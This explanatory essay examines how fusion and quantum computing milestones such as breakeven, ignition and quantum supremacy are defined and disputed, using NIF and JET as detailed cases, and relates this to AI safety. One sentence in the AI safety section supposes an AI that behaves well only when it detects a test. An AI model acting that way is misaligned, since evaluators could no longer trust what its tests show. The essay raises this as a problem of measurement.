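# Contested milestone claims in fusion energy and quantum computing, and what they show for AI safety research

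## Fusion energy, quantum computing and the milestones on the way to them

The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, has two claimed dates for its first ignition of fusion fuel. Abu-Shawareb, Acree and colleagues claimed ignition in an experiment on 8 August 2021, when the fuel heated itself faster than it lost heat (*Lawson criterion for ignition exceeded in an inertial fusion experiment*, 2022). The U.S. Department of Energy announced ignition in an experiment on 5 December 2022, when the fusion reactions released more energy than the laser had delivered (*DOE National Laboratory Makes History by Achieving Fusion Ignition*, 2022).

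Both statements can be true because they use the same word for two different results. Similar disputes have recurred throughout the history of fusion energy and quantum computing. Fusion researchers want to generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, the process that powers the Sun. Quantum computing researchers want to use the quantum states of atoms, light or tiny circuits to solve problems that would take ordinary computers far too long. Neither group has reached its end goal after decades of work, and both use milestones, which are stated results short of that goal that researchers offer as signs of progress. Examples are scientific breakeven and ignition in fusion, and quantum supremacy and logical qubits in quantum computing. Claims to have reached these milestones have drawn objections, usually because the parties had counted different things rather than because the data were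 wrong. People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) also have a distant goal and have to choose what to count as progress towards it.

### Fusion

When two light nuclei fuse, the products weigh slightly less than the ingredients did, and the missing mass appears as energy. The difficulty is that nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which in practice means at very high temperature. Most laboratory experiments aim for the easiest case, a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen: deuterium, whose nucleus has one neutron, and tritium, whose nucleus has two. The reaction is

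D + T → helium-4 (3.5 MeV) + neutron (14.1 MeV)

where MeV stands for a million electronvolts, a unit for the energies of single particles. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Explains...Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Fuel*, one gram of this fuel releases as much energy as about 2,400 gallons of oil. Deuterium is plentiful in seawater. Tritium is not: half of any stock decays within about 12 years, and a power plant would have to make its own by exposing lithium to neutrons.

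The helium nucleus, also called an alpha particle, carries about a fifth of the energy. It has a charge, so it collides with the surrounding fuel and heats it. The neutron, which has no charge, escapes the fuel with the rest of the energy. A power plant would catch the neutrons in its walls and use the heat to make steam to drive a turbine.

Alpha heating has to compete with losses. At these temperatures the electrons come off the nuclei and the gas becomes a plasma, and the electrons radiate x-rays as they swerve past the nuclei. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, write the condition for alpha heating to keep up with this radiation, per unit of volume, roughly as

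¼ · f · n² · ⟨σv⟩ · E ≥ C · n² · √T

Here n is the density of nuclei (half deuterium and half tritium, hence the ¼), E is the energy of one reaction, f is the fraction of that energy carried by the alpha particle, T is the temperature and C is a constant. ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei react, and it rises steeply with temperature over the relevant range. Density is squared on both sides and cancels, so which side is larger depends only on temperature. The left side becomes larger than the right at about 50 million degrees.

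That figure assumes perfect insulation, but real plasmas also lose heat by conduction. *Nuclear fusion* (Evroux, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, puts the requirement above 100 million degrees. The fuel must also hold together long enough for many reactions to happen. In 1955 the physicist John Lawson worked out that the ratio of the energy a plasma returns to the energy spent heating it depends on its temperature and on its density multiplied by how long it lasts. A thin plasma that lasts can therefore do as well as a dense one that lasts only an instant, and researchers have pursued both.

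Magnetic confinement uses a thin plasma, nearly a million times less dense than air according to *Fusion Energy*, a guide from ITER, the international project building the largest magnetic confinement machine. Magnetic fields hold the plasma away from the chamber walls. In the most common design, the tokamak, the chamber is ring-shaped. The fields also hold the alpha particles, so they keep heating the fuel.

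Laser fusion works by making the fuel very dense. At the National Ignition Facility, 192 laser beams enter a metal cylinder about a centimetre tall and heat its inner wall, which gives off x-rays. A diamond capsule two millimetres across, containing frozen deuterium and tritium, hangs in the middle. The x-rays blast off the capsule's outer surface, and the recoil drives the rest inwards at close to 400 kilometres per second. *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, 2024) reports that the cold fuel becomes 1,000 to 2,000 times denser and a hot spot forms at the centre. If the hot spot ignites, the burn spreads into the cold fuel around it. Only the fuel's own inertia holds it in place, and the burn lasts about a tenth of a billionth of a second.

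The end goal of fusion research is a plant that sells electricity, which requires getting much more energy out of the fuel than went in. The usual measure is scientific gain, the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the plasma or, in laser fusion, to the target. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical power will probably take a gain of at least 20 with magnetic confinement and 100 with lasers. Engineers also still need wall materials that survive years of neutrons, a way to breed tritium at scale, and robots that can repair a machine no person can enter. Laser fusion further requires mass-produced fuel capsules and a laser that can fire continually.

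Nobody has built such a plant, and estimates of when somebody will vary widely. Evroux reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences aims for net fusion power and electricity generation by around 2030, and that South Korea wants a demonstration reactor by 2035. ITER, which 34 countries launched in 2007, expects to start running on deuterium and tritium by 2039, and its own guide places fusion power plants in the second half of the century.

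### Quantum computing

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A qubit is a physical system, such as a superconducting circuit or a single atom, with two distinguishable states. Under quantum mechanics, it can be in a combination of the two, which physicists write as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Reading the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and destroys the combination.

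Describing n qubits in general takes 2ⁿ numbers like α and β, one for every possible string of n zeros and ones. For 53 qubits that is about 10¹⁶ numbers, which is why ordinary computers struggle to keep track of even a modest quantum machine. Reading the machine returns only one string, so it can't usefully try 10¹⁶ answers at once. A quantum algorithm has to make the contributions to wrong answers cancel and those to right answers add up. It does this with gates, which are controlled operations on one or two qubits at a time. A sequence of gates is called a circuit. Researchers know such algorithms for a limited set of problems. The most famous is Shor's algorithm, which finds the prime factors of large numbers.

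Stray heat, imperfect control pulses and unwanted contact with the surroundings all disturb qubits, and every gate adds a chance of error. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (LaRose, 2024) gives average errors of 0.16% for one-qubit gates and 0.62% for two-qubit gates on the processor Google used in its 2019 claim of quantum supremacy. LaRose calls this performance extremely good, and for a single gate it is, but errors compound. If each gate fails independently 0.62% of the time, a run of 100 gates finishes without an error about 54% of the time, a run of 500 less than 5% of the time, and a run of 10,000 practically never. Google's circuit had 53 qubits and 20 layers of gates. The team estimated its fidelity, a number from 0 to 1 for how close a noisy computation comes to the ideal one, at 0.002, which means very roughly that one output in 500 carried the intended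 signal and the rest were noise.

A long computation therefore needs error correction. An ordinary computer can protect a bit by keeping copies and taking a majority vote, but an unknown quantum state cannot be copied. Researchers instead spread one unit of quantum information, called a logical qubit, across several hardware units, called physical qubits. They then measure whether neighbouring qubits still agree in certain ways, which reveals many errors without revealing the information itself, which would destroy it. The extra qubits and gates also introduce errors, so the scheme helps only when the hardware's error rate is already low enough. Error correction also takes time, and LaRose notes that some algorithms with a theoretical speed advantage lose it once this overhead is included.

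The end goal of quantum computing is a machine that reliably runs long, useful computations, such as factoring large numbers or working out how molecules behave. LaRose describes error correction as the final frontier for problems like factoring. A quantum computer can beat ordinary computers at some task well before it reaches that goal, and the task may have no practical use.

### Why programmes set milestones

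No fusion plant has ever sold electricity, so a funder who looked only at that goal would see the same result every year, whether the work was going well or badly. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, deals with this by asking about intermediate results before it funds a programme. George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, drew up eight questions for anyone who proposes one. The last, as given in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, is "What are the mid-term and final “exams” to check for success?" The Learning Agency's *Does the Heilmeier Catechism Need a 2.0* reports that many agencies on the DARPA model have chosen programmes with the same questions.

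Milestones serve as a neutral check on progress. Lawson's analysis has given fusion researchers a direction since the 1950s, because it lets them place very different machines on one chart and see which are closer to breakeven. But the guidance is partial. Wurzel and Hsu point out that most private fusion companies have picked designs with lower temperatures and Lawson values than the record holders, because they expect those designs to be easier to sell.

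Milestones also sustain institutions. Victor Reis, a former Department of Energy official, recalled that after the Cold War people were saying the country did not need the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (*National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone*, Physics Today, 2022). He said the ignition laser was the big project the laboratory needed. In the department's December 2022 press release on ignition, Senator Charles Schumer announced an authorisation of over $624 million for this line of research. In the same release, the laboratory's director spoke of a vision that had driven 60 years of work. A milestone can keep up morale in this way when the end goal lies beyond most people's careers.

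A milestone with a date lets the public see when a programme falls behind. The National Ignition Facility missed its 2012 target for ignition. By 2016, the agency in charge doubted that the laser would ever achieve ignition and gave more emphasis to the facility's other experiments.

These uses conflict. A laboratory that needs the milestone for its budget has a motive to choose the definition it can meet soonest, while a funder who wants an honest test needs a definition that doesn't change. Even if everyone acts in good faith, a loose definition at the start of the work is enough to cause trouble.

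### What a milestone claim must fix

Five things have to be settled before anyone can say whether a claim is true, preferably before the experiment.

1. The quantity, meaning what the researchers measure: energy released, time to finish a computation, errors per step.
2. The system boundary or the comparator. The system boundary is the line that decides which inputs and outputs the measurement counts. In laser fusion the input could be the light that reaches the target or the electricity that the laser draws, and the second is far larger. A claim to have beaten something needs a comparator, which is whatever the result must beat. Comparators can improve after the event: LaRose calls quantum advantage "a moving target" because the best ordinary computers and algorithms keep changing.
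3. The threshold, or how much is enough. Scientific breakeven means a gain of 1, which is a natural number to pick but well short of the 20 or 100 that a power plant would probably need.
4. The evidence accepted. One success may suffice, or the claim may require repetition, peer review or an independent check. Officials announced the December 2022 result before peer review. Mark Herrmann, a programme director at Livermore, told Physics Today that he would have preferred a journal, but that the news was sure to leak.
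5. Who decides. It may be the team itself, its funder, an outside committee or its rivals. For ignition, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences supplied a definition and the Department of Energy adopted it, according to Hurricane (2023), in *How ignition and target gain > 1 was achieved in inertial fusion*. Quantum advantage has no such referee, and LaRose finds no standard definition of the term.

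Change any one of these and the same data can go from success to failure.

### The end goal of AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems do what they should and how to find out when they don't. Its end goal is advanced AI that reliably does what it should, even in untested situations and on tasks where it is more capable than the people who check its work. That goal is distant partly because the systems keep changing, so a method that works on one generation may fail on the next. It would also be hard to tell when the goal had been reached. A meter on the grid would show whether a fusion plant delivers power, and anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors, but there is no comparable way to measure an AI system's reliability. People disagree about what a system should do. Good behaviour in a thousand tests doesn't show what the system would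 do in a case the tests left out, and a system able to tell a test from ordinary use might behave well only in the test. For a long time, a safe system would look the same as one whose rare failures have not happened yet.

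## Scientific breakeven and the boundary around the energy count

Researchers at the National Ignition Facility can measure a shot's fusion energy to within about 5% by counting neutrons. Arguments about breakeven have mostly been about which input energy to divide this by to calculate the gain. A shot uses hundreds of megajoules (MJ) of electricity, of which about 20 kilojoules (kJ) reaches the fuel. A laboratory can therefore report a gain many times higher for the same experiment by counting the input at a later step.

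### One output, several inputs

In his 2023 talk, Hurricane traced the energy from the 300 to 400 MJ of electricity stored in the capacitors that feed the lasers. It leaves the lasers as about 3 MJ of infrared light and enters the target chamber as about 2 MJ of ultraviolet. The capsule absorbs about 250 kJ of this as x-rays, and about 20 kJ reaches the fuel.

Gain can be calculated by dividing the energy output by the energy at any stage. The table does this at four stages for the shots of August 2021 and December 2022. The fuel and capsule gains come from Abu-Shawareb. The electricity figure is rounded to 300 MJ, as in the Breakthrough Institute's December 2022 essay *Fusion Breakeven Is a Science Breakthrough*.

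| Ratio | Fusion energy divided by | August 2021 | December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel gain | energy that reaches the fuel (about 18 kJ in both shots) | 73 | 173 |
| Capsule gain | x-ray energy that the capsule absorbs (roughly 250 kJ) | 5.8 | 12 |
| Scientific gain, or target gain | laser light delivered to the target (1.89 MJ, then 2.05 MJ) | 0.72 | 1.54 |
| Wall-plug gain | electricity that the lasers draw (about 300 MJ) | 0.005 | 0.01 |

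The scientific and wall-plug rows use Hurricane's output figures of 1.37 MJ and 3.15 MJ. Abu-Shawareb later gave 1.3 MJ and 3.1 MJ, which would lower each scientific gain by about 0.03.

Only the second shot, in December, reached scientific breakeven, though the first already had a gain above 1 by the two narrower energy counts. Whether the first shot achieved ignition is a separate dispute. If the laboratory had counted the infrared light instead of the ultraviolet, the December gain would have been about 1.05, and a slightly worse shot would have fallen below 1.

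The wall-plug figures are the least certain. Biello (2014), in *A Milestone on the Long and Winding Road to Fusion*, put the electricity for the lasers at 190 MJ or more, and Hurricane's upper figure is about twice that. At 400 MJ, the December shot's wall-plug gain is 0.008 instead of 0.01, a difference that matters little while the gain is around 1%.

A power plant sells electricity, not heat, so the last ratio needs a new numerator as well. Wurzel and Hsu define engineering gain as the electricity a plant sends to the grid divided by the electricity it feeds back to keep its own fusion going. To see what this depends on, follow one unit of electricity around the plant. A fraction η_E of it arrives at the plasma or target as heating. Fusion adds Q_sci times that amount, where Q_sci is the scientific gain, and the heating energy itself comes out again as heat. The plant therefore collects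 η_E × (Q_sci + 1). Its turbines turn a fraction η_elec of the heat into electricity, and one unit goes back to start the next round. What remains for the grid is

Q_eng = η_elec · η_E · (Q_sci + 1) − 1

A fusion plant makes net electricity when it generates more than it uses. Steam turbines convert about 40% of the heat into electricity. Wurzel and Hsu expect a plant's lasers to deliver 10% of the electricity they use to the target as light, which puts the threshold for net electricity at a scientific gain of 24. For magnetic confinement, they put the heating efficiency at 70%, which lowers the threshold to about 2.6. The National Ignition Facility's lasers convert only about 0.7% of their electricity into light, so a plant that used them would need a gain of about 365.

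A plant that only covers its own consumption has no electricity left to sell. Wurzel and Hsu's rule of thumb is that scientific gain times heating efficiency should be at least 10, which is why they require a gain of 100 for lasers. *Scientific Breakeven for Fusion Energy*, an unsigned note from October 2013, gives a gain of 70 as typical of laser plant designs, and the Breakthrough Institute estimates 20 to 80. At a gain of 70 and a laser efficiency of 10%, the plant would sell about 1.8 units of electricity for every unit it fed back. The December 2022 shot had a gain of 1.54. The best shot listed in Wurzel and Hsu's *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025), from April 2025, had a gain of 4.13.

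In principle, a plant could produce surplus electricity without reaching scientific breakeven. If it recovered 95% of its output as electricity and returned that as heating at 90% efficiency, the formula gives a small surplus at a scientific gain of only 0.5. No steam turbine comes near 95%, but the example shows that a gain of exactly 1 has no special significance for the grid.

### The breakeven of September 2013

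Livermore first claimed scientific breakeven nine years before the shot that reached it. Early on 28 September 2013, its National Ignition Facility produced 5 × 10¹⁵ neutrons, or about 14 kJ of fusion energy, nearly 75% more than its previous best. The next day Edward Moses, then head of the laboratory's laser programme, wrote in a memo to collaborating laboratories that the fusion energy had exceeded the energy put into the imploding fuel. He added, "This is called scientific break-even" (quoted in Kramer, 2013, *A muted milestone for the National Ignition Facility*).

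The laboratory couldn't comment publicly because the US government had shut down over its budget and officials had told the weapons laboratories not to communicate externally. A local newspaper in Livermore published the story first. On 7 October the BBC reported that the reaction had released more energy than the fuel absorbed, a first for any fusion facility. This accurately described fuel gain, but Clery (2013) recounted in *Fusion "Breakthrough" at NIF?* that a rush of more effusive headlines followed.

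Even reporters who had seen the memo placed the boundary differently. Kramer counted the energy in the fuel as the input, while Clery counted the x-ray energy absorbed in imploding the capsule, which is much larger. According to slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the capsule absorbs 150 to 250 kJ, so a yield of 14 kJ would be a gain of less than 0.1.

Kramer's figure for the fuel is also inconsistent. He gave it as about 4 kJ and called this roughly 1% of the laser's 1.8 MJ, but 4 kJ is about 0.2%, and 1% would be 18 kJ. The shot was well past fuel breakeven if the 4 kJ figure is right, but fell short if the 1% figure is right, because less than 18 kJ came out.

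A reader commenting on Clery's article objected that nobody can measure the energy that enters the fuel, and that researchers deduce it from simulations with many adjustable parameters. Another reader replied that simulations can get an energy budget right even if they miss other problems. The objection doesn't refute the result, but it identifies a drawback of drawing the boundary around the fuel. The energy that enters the fuel has to be estimated with a model, whereas instruments can measure the laser's energy directly.

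*Scientific Breakeven for Fusion Energy*, a rebuttal hosted on a Princeton fusion laboratory's website, disputed the use of the word "breakeven" but not the data. In 1972, in the paper that first described laser fusion, John Nuckolls and colleagues had introduced gain as fusion energy divided by laser energy. A 1974 review defined breakeven as the point where the two energies are equal. A Livermore paper in *Applied Optics* then used "scientific breakeven" for a target gain of 1, so the definition was Livermore's own. A 2013 National Academy of Sciences report kept this definition and counted the metal cylinder as part of the target.

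Moses himself wrote in 2007 that the facility was meant to reach scientific breakeven by releasing more energy than its laser pulse carried. By that standard, the best gain as of 15 October 2013 was 0.0078, about 125 times too low.

The rebuttal is right about the term "scientific breakeven". Anyone who knew the goal in 2007 and heard in 2013 that the laboratory had reached scientific breakeven would have concluded that it had met the goal. Robert McCrory, who directed the laser fusion laboratory at the University of Rochester, likewise told Laser Focus World in *Progress at NIF, but no 'breakthrough'* that the shot fell short of the old goal of scientific breakeven. In fairness to Moses, his memo went to people who knew the numbers, and the trouble began when the phrase spread beyond them.

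### The case for fuel gain

The same critics thought well of the experiment. Betti and McCrory (2013), in *The significance of the latest NIF results*, called it a very important step, though not one that would bring cheap electricity. Michael Campbell, a former director of the facility, told Clery that it was a good experiment but that he worried about overselling each step. Hurricane and colleagues reported "fuel gain" above 1 in a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* in February 2014 and presented it as a step toward ignition.

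Fuel gain and scientific gain differ only by the share of the input that reaches the fuel:

scientific gain = (share of input that reaches the fuel) × (fuel gain)

For laser fusion that uses x-rays, Wurzel and Hsu put the share at about 0.009. A fuel gain of 1 therefore means a scientific gain of around 0.009, close to the 0.0078 in the rebuttal. A scientific gain of 1 requires a fuel gain above 110.

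Under this formula, researchers can raise scientific gain by getting more of the laser's energy into the fuel or by making the fuel burn better. Almost all the progress came from better burning. In the December 2022 shot, the share of laser energy reaching the fuel was still about 0.9%, but the fuel gain had risen to 173. In 2013, scientific gain was below 0.01, so anyone tracking it alone might have missed what had changed. The team had reshaped the laser pulse to keep the implosion stable, and according to Moses's memo, alpha particles had doubled the energy yield by heating the fuel. A design can't reach ignition without this heating, however good its laser is.

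Wurzel and Hsu still prefer scientific gain for judging how much physics remains to be solved. Fuel gain leaves out the losses between the edge of the experiment and the fuel, such as laser light that scatters back off the plasma, and those losses are physics problems too.

Fuel gain also has more than one definition. Some researchers divide the fusion yield by the energy the fuel absorbs during the implosion, others by the energy it contains just before ignition. A team at OMEGA, a laser at Rochester, reported a fuel gain above 1 from its 2021 shots by dividing only by the energy in the central hot spot. The scientific gain of those shots was 0.02 to 0.03.

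The National Ignition Facility has broken even three times, each by a different measure. Fuel gain passed 1 in September 2013. Capsule gain rose from 0.75 in February 2021 to 5.8 that August. Scientific gain passed 1 in December 2022.

### Tokamak gains

In a tokamak, particle beams and radio waves heat the plasma from outside, and the plasma absorbs about 90% of their power. Fuel gain and scientific gain are therefore nearly equal, so moving the boundary inwards barely raises the reported figure, and researchers often write Q for either. Tokamak figures are still open to dispute because they depend on when researchers take the ratio and which fuel they use.

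JET, the Joint European Torus in England, holds the record. People often quote its 1997 gain as 0.67. Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 tables list the two best shots, both from 31 October 1997, at 0.62 and 0.63, with about 16 megawatts (MW) of fusion power from 26 MW of heating. Their earlier paper gave 0.64. A gain of 0.67 would require an input of 24 MW, so the disagreement is over 2 MW of input power.

A larger adjustment is possible. While a plasma is still warming up, some of the heating raises its temperature and only the rest replaces what it loses. Researchers at JET and at JT-60, a Japanese tokamak, subtracted the warming part from the input:

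Q* = fusion power / (heating power absorbed − rate at which the plasma's stored energy rises)

Suppose a plasma absorbs 26 MW, of which 6 MW is still warming it up, and releases 16 MW from fusion. The ratio of fusion power to absorbed power is 0.62, or 0.80 if the 6 MW is first subtracted from the absorbed power. The adjusted ratio is a reasonable estimate of how the same plasma would perform if it held steady, but it can reach 1 even when the fuel releases less energy than it absorbs. Researchers at TFTR, a tokamak at Princeton, did not make this subtraction. Wurzel and Hsu follow them, so that a gain of 1 means the same on every machine.

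In the 1990s, the team at JT-60U, a Japanese fusion machine, claimed a gain above 1 from experiments that used only deuterium, which fuses far less readily than a mixture of deuterium and tritium. They measured the plasma's temperature, its density and how well it held its heat. From these measurements they calculated how much energy the mixture would have released under the same conditions, and they called the result an equivalent gain.

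The claim has some support. Wurzel and Hsu list a 1998 JT-60U shot with a triple product (density times temperature times the time the plasma holds its heat) of 5.6 × 10²⁰ m⁻³ keV s. For a pure and perfectly uniform deuterium-tritium plasma, they calculate that a fuel gain of 1 requires at least 4.6 × 10²⁰. Real plasmas are hottest in the middle and contain impurities, and at these temperatures both raise the requirement. The extrapolation also assumes that the plasma would have behaved the same way with tritium. Wurzel and Hsu's table of gains counts only fusion energy that an experiment released, and it does not include JT-60U.

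The triple product is an imperfect guide to gain. TFTR set the tokamak record of 7.9 × 10²⁰ in February 1995, in a shot with a gain of only 0.16. The plasma was exceptionally hot, but extra heat does not make up for lower density or poorer confinement.

JET later set records for the total energy released by a fusion experiment in a single shot, with 59 MJ in December 2021 and 69 MJ in October 2023. One of its two best shots of 1997 had released about 14 MJ. Yet the gains of the new record shots were 0.33 and 0.37, little more than half the earlier record gain. Total energy grows with the length of the pulse, so it can rise while the gain falls. Wurzel and Hsu point out that these campaigns never aimed at a record gain. The campaigns were meant to demonstrate long pulses and rehearse for ITER, so total energy is a reasonable thing to report, but it doesn't measure how close JET came to breakeven.

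### What the public heard

ITER is meant to produce 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, a gain of 10. Popular accounts often shortened this to ten times the energy put in. Steven Krivit, a journalist who runs the website New Energy Times, complained that the public would think the whole plant consumes only 50 MW. The magnets, refrigeration and heating systems draw far more than that from the grid. The ITER Organization says that the gain of 10 refers to heating power that enters the plasma, and that the machine is an experiment that will not generate electricity.

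ITER is right about what the number means to physicists, but as Krivit says, most readers would not have known that. The two readings differ greatly. The fusion and the heating would together produce 550 MW of heat, which turbines could turn into about 220 MW of electricity. At 70% efficiency, the heating systems would use 71 MW of that. A plant like ITER would therefore have electricity to sell only if everything else on the site used less than about 150 MW, which can't be determined from a gain of 10.

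Krivit raised the same complaint about Livermore's announcement in December 2022. According to the Breakthrough Institute, Jennifer Granholm, the US energy secretary, confirmed a "net energy gain". Three months later, Hurricane showed physicists a slide denying a net energy gain, because of the electricity the facility consumes. WHYY's *Why the nuclear fusion 'net energy gain' is more hype than breakthrough* repeats Krivit's criticism that the laboratory's press release left out such details. The same article says the 2.05 MJ of laser light went directly into the fuel, but only about 18 kJ did. The boundary is evidently easy to misplace, even in an article about misleading energy counts.

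### What each boundary is good for

Fuel gain is useful to the people who design capsules and laser pulses because it reflects what they change and leaves out the laser, which they mostly can't change. Capsule gain helps them locate a fault because it excludes x-rays that never reach the capsule. If capsule gain is good but scientific gain is poor, the fault is probably in the metal cylinder.

Scientific gain is the best of these measures for comparing experiments and for telling the public how the physics is progressing. Both energies are measurable, and the definition has been stable since the 1970s. The measure covers all the plasma physics but not the efficiency of the heating equipment.

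Wall-plug gain includes that equipment, so its value depends on whether anyone tried to make the equipment efficient. According to the Breakthrough Institute, the builders of the National Ignition Facility chose an inefficient kind of laser in the 1990s because it was cheap, and the best current lasers are 10 to 20 times more efficient. A wall-plug gain of 0.01 is therefore weak evidence against laser fusion. The figure is still a useful corrective, because even with lasers 20 times as efficient, the record shot of April 2025 would have produced only a little over half as much energy as it used in electricity. Wurzel and Hsu would reserve the comparison with the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk for a wall-plug gain of 1.

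An investor or an energy ministry needs to know the engineering gain, and no experiment has achieved a positive one. That ratio also leaves out how often the machine can fire. The National Ignition Facility can fire at most a few shots a day, while a power plant of the same type would need about ten every second.

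## Two definitions of ignition at the National Ignition Facility

The physicists who ran the August 2021 shot at the National Ignition Facility say it ignited because the fuel heated itself faster than it cooled. The Department of Energy defines ignition as a fusion yield greater than the laser energy delivered to the target, and no shot met that definition until December 2022.

### Ignition as self-heating

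Physicists usually call the self-heating condition the Lawson criterion, but Wurzel and Hsu point out that Lawson himself was looking for "criteria for a useful thermonuclear reactor", and he took "useful" to mean an energy gain of 2. Later physicists kept his method of adding up everything that heats the plasma and everything that cools it.

For the hot spot at the centre of a laser-driven capsule, Abu-Shawareb and colleagues write the balance per gram of fuel as

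c · dT/dt = f_α · Q_α − f_B · Q_B − Q_e − (p/m) · dV/dt

The left side is the fuel's heat capacity times the rate at which its temperature rises. Q_α is the heating by alpha particles, and f_α is the fraction of them that stop in the hot plasma, typically 0.7 to 0.8. Q_B is the energy that leaves as x-rays. Its multiplier f_B rises above 1 if capsule material has mixed into the fuel, because heavier atoms radiate more. Q_e is the heat that electrons conduct into the colder fuel outside. The last term is mechanical work, where p is the pressure, m the mass and V the volume. This work heats the fuel while V shrinks during the implosion, then becomes a loss when the hot spot rebounds and V grows.

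With ρ for density, R for the radius of the hot spot, v for the speed at which its edge moves outwards and ⟨σv⟩ again for how readily the nuclei react, the four terms scale as follows:

- alpha heating: ρ · ⟨σv⟩
- radiation: ρ · √T
- conduction: T^3.5 / (ρ · R²)
- expansion: T · v / R

Dividing each term by ρ leaves density and radius only as the product ρR. The expansion speed depends mainly on temperature, so T and ρR determine whether alpha heating exceeds the losses. The product ρR is laser fusion's counterpart to Lawson's density multiplied by time, since a larger or denser ball of fuel takes longer to fly apart.

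A rough calculation from the paper's coefficients, its measured averages and standard reaction rates shows how much alpha heating grew relative to energy losses in 2021. In February's record shot, alpha heating about equalled the losses from radiation and conduction combined, leaving nothing to offset the energy lost to expansion. In August, it was about three times the combined radiation and conduction losses.

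If alpha heating exceeds cooling for long enough, the hotter fuel reacts faster, which heats it further. This runaway takes some tens of trillionths of a second, and the fuel's expansion soon ends it. Under the self-heating definition, ignition is the start of this runaway. It is a step beyond a "burning plasma", in which alpha particles supply more heat than the implosion does but cooling can still exceed alpha heating.

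### A definition from outside the laboratory

The other definition comes from the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997). The National Academies' *Executive Summary* of the review contains both definitions. Its main text describes ignition as a condition in which the first fusion energy causes more fusion before the fuel flies apart. A footnote to the word "ignition" defines it as producing more fusion energy than the laser energy that strikes the target, and counts the metal cylinder as part of the target.

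The United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 and now planned to maintain them through experiments and simulations, a policy known as stockpile stewardship that included the proposed laser. The Department of Energy wanted regular reviews of the laser fusion programme but, according to Fusion Program Notes' *ICF Academy Panel Report* (1997), had abolished its own advisory committee at the end of 1995. Victor Reis, the assistant secretary in charge of weapons programmes, therefore asked the National Research Council for a panel. Slightly less than half of the panel's members had no previous contact with laser fusion, and only a few knew weapons physics. The panel was not fully independent, since the department paid for the work and the chair, Steven Koonin, had also led the previous review in 1990.

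The panel had to judge whether a laser costing $1.148 billion was ready to attempt ignition. A ratio of two energies suited this task because outsiders could check it. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues say that people sometimes conflated ignition with gain for simplicity, and that methods for judging the power balance close to ignition became available only in the 2010s.

The ratio was also a fair proxy for self-heating. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Prospects for Inertial Fusion Energy* (2013) works through an example in which about 1 MJ of laser light drives the target, but the implosion puts only 7 to 10 kJ of heat into the hot spot. A yield of 1 MJ is at least 100 times that heat, and only runaway self-heating could account for it.

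Hurricane says that the department adopted the panel's definition, but the department can't have relied on the review at first. In March 1997 a federal court ruled that the review did not comply with the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs outside panels that advise the government. A court order then barred the department from using the review until March 2000. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013) still used the panel's definition, which it gave as "gain greater than unity", and Livermore applied the definition to its own results.

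### From 2009 to August 2021

The 1997 panel thought ignition "likely, but not guaranteed". The National Research Council's two main uncertainties were how the laser light would interact with plasma inside the metal cylinder and how unstable the imploding capsule would be.

The National Ignition Facility opened in 2009 and began experiments with frozen deuterium-tritium fuel in June 2011. Plasma in the cylinder around the fuel capsule disrupted the laser beams, so the capsules imploded unevenly, and instabilities were worse than the designers had expected. The best yield of 2011 and 2012 was 2.5 kJ, about 0.14% of the laser's design energy of 1.8 MJ. Cartlidge (2022), in *National Ignition Facility’s laser-fusion milestone ignites debate*, reports that the programs the team used to plan its shots had underestimated the difficulties. After the facility missed its 2012 target, the National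 Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that oversees it, put ignition aside and concentrated on understanding the implosions.

The team then raised the laser power at the start of the pulse, which made the implosion more stable but reduced compression. Yields eventually reached 25 kJ and stalled there, and an official review found it unclear whether the facility could ever achieve ignition. Thomas (2022), in *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal*, dates that review to 2015, while Physics Today cites a report from 2016.

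Later designs used diamond capsules instead of plastic ones, and then larger diamond capsules that took more energy into the hot spot. For the August 2021 shot, the team made several modest changes. They narrowed the holes through which the laser enters the cylinder so that less radiation escaped, and used the energy saved to keep the laser at full power for longer. They also thinned the glass tube that fills the capsule from 5 to 2 micrometres, and the capsule had far fewer defects. The yield of 1.37 MJ was eight times the previous record and more than twice what the team expected.

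### Nine formulations of one criterion

Livermore did not claim ignition at first. Laser Focus World's *LLNL's National Ignition Facility achieves 1.3 MJ fusion ignition* (2021) described researchers as only "at the threshold" of ignition, despite its headline. In its annual report, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022) cited the Academy's definition and put the yield at about 70% of the goal. In August 2022, Abu-Shawareb and colleagues announced in *Physical Review Letters* that the 1.3 MJ shot had ignited by nine formulations of the Lawson criterion.

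One of these compares the energy of the alpha particles with the heat in the hot spot:

E_α / (2 · E_hs) > 1.4

The alpha energy is divided by 2 because only about half the fusion has happened by peak burn. Alpha particles carry a fifth of the yield, so in August 2021 they carried 274 kJ. Half of that, divided by the 55 kJ in the hot spot, gives a ratio of 2.5. The same calculation for the February shot gives 0.98.

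Another formulation, by John Lindl and colleagues, multiplies the hot spot's pressure, in units of 420 billion atmospheres, by its radius, in units of 50 micrometres. The result must be above 1. Lindl's group chose that threshold to mark the point where alpha heating doubles the temperature. At that point, the yield is about 30 times what compression alone would have produced. Four more formulations are curves on a chart of temperature against ρR.

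Given the uncertainty in the measurements, the team estimated a probability of at least 99.6% that the August shot had passed each test. For one test, whether the temperature rise was still accelerating at maximum compression, the team's table lists a yes based on simulations instead of a probability. The last line of the table shows that the shot did not achieve ignition under the 1997 definition.

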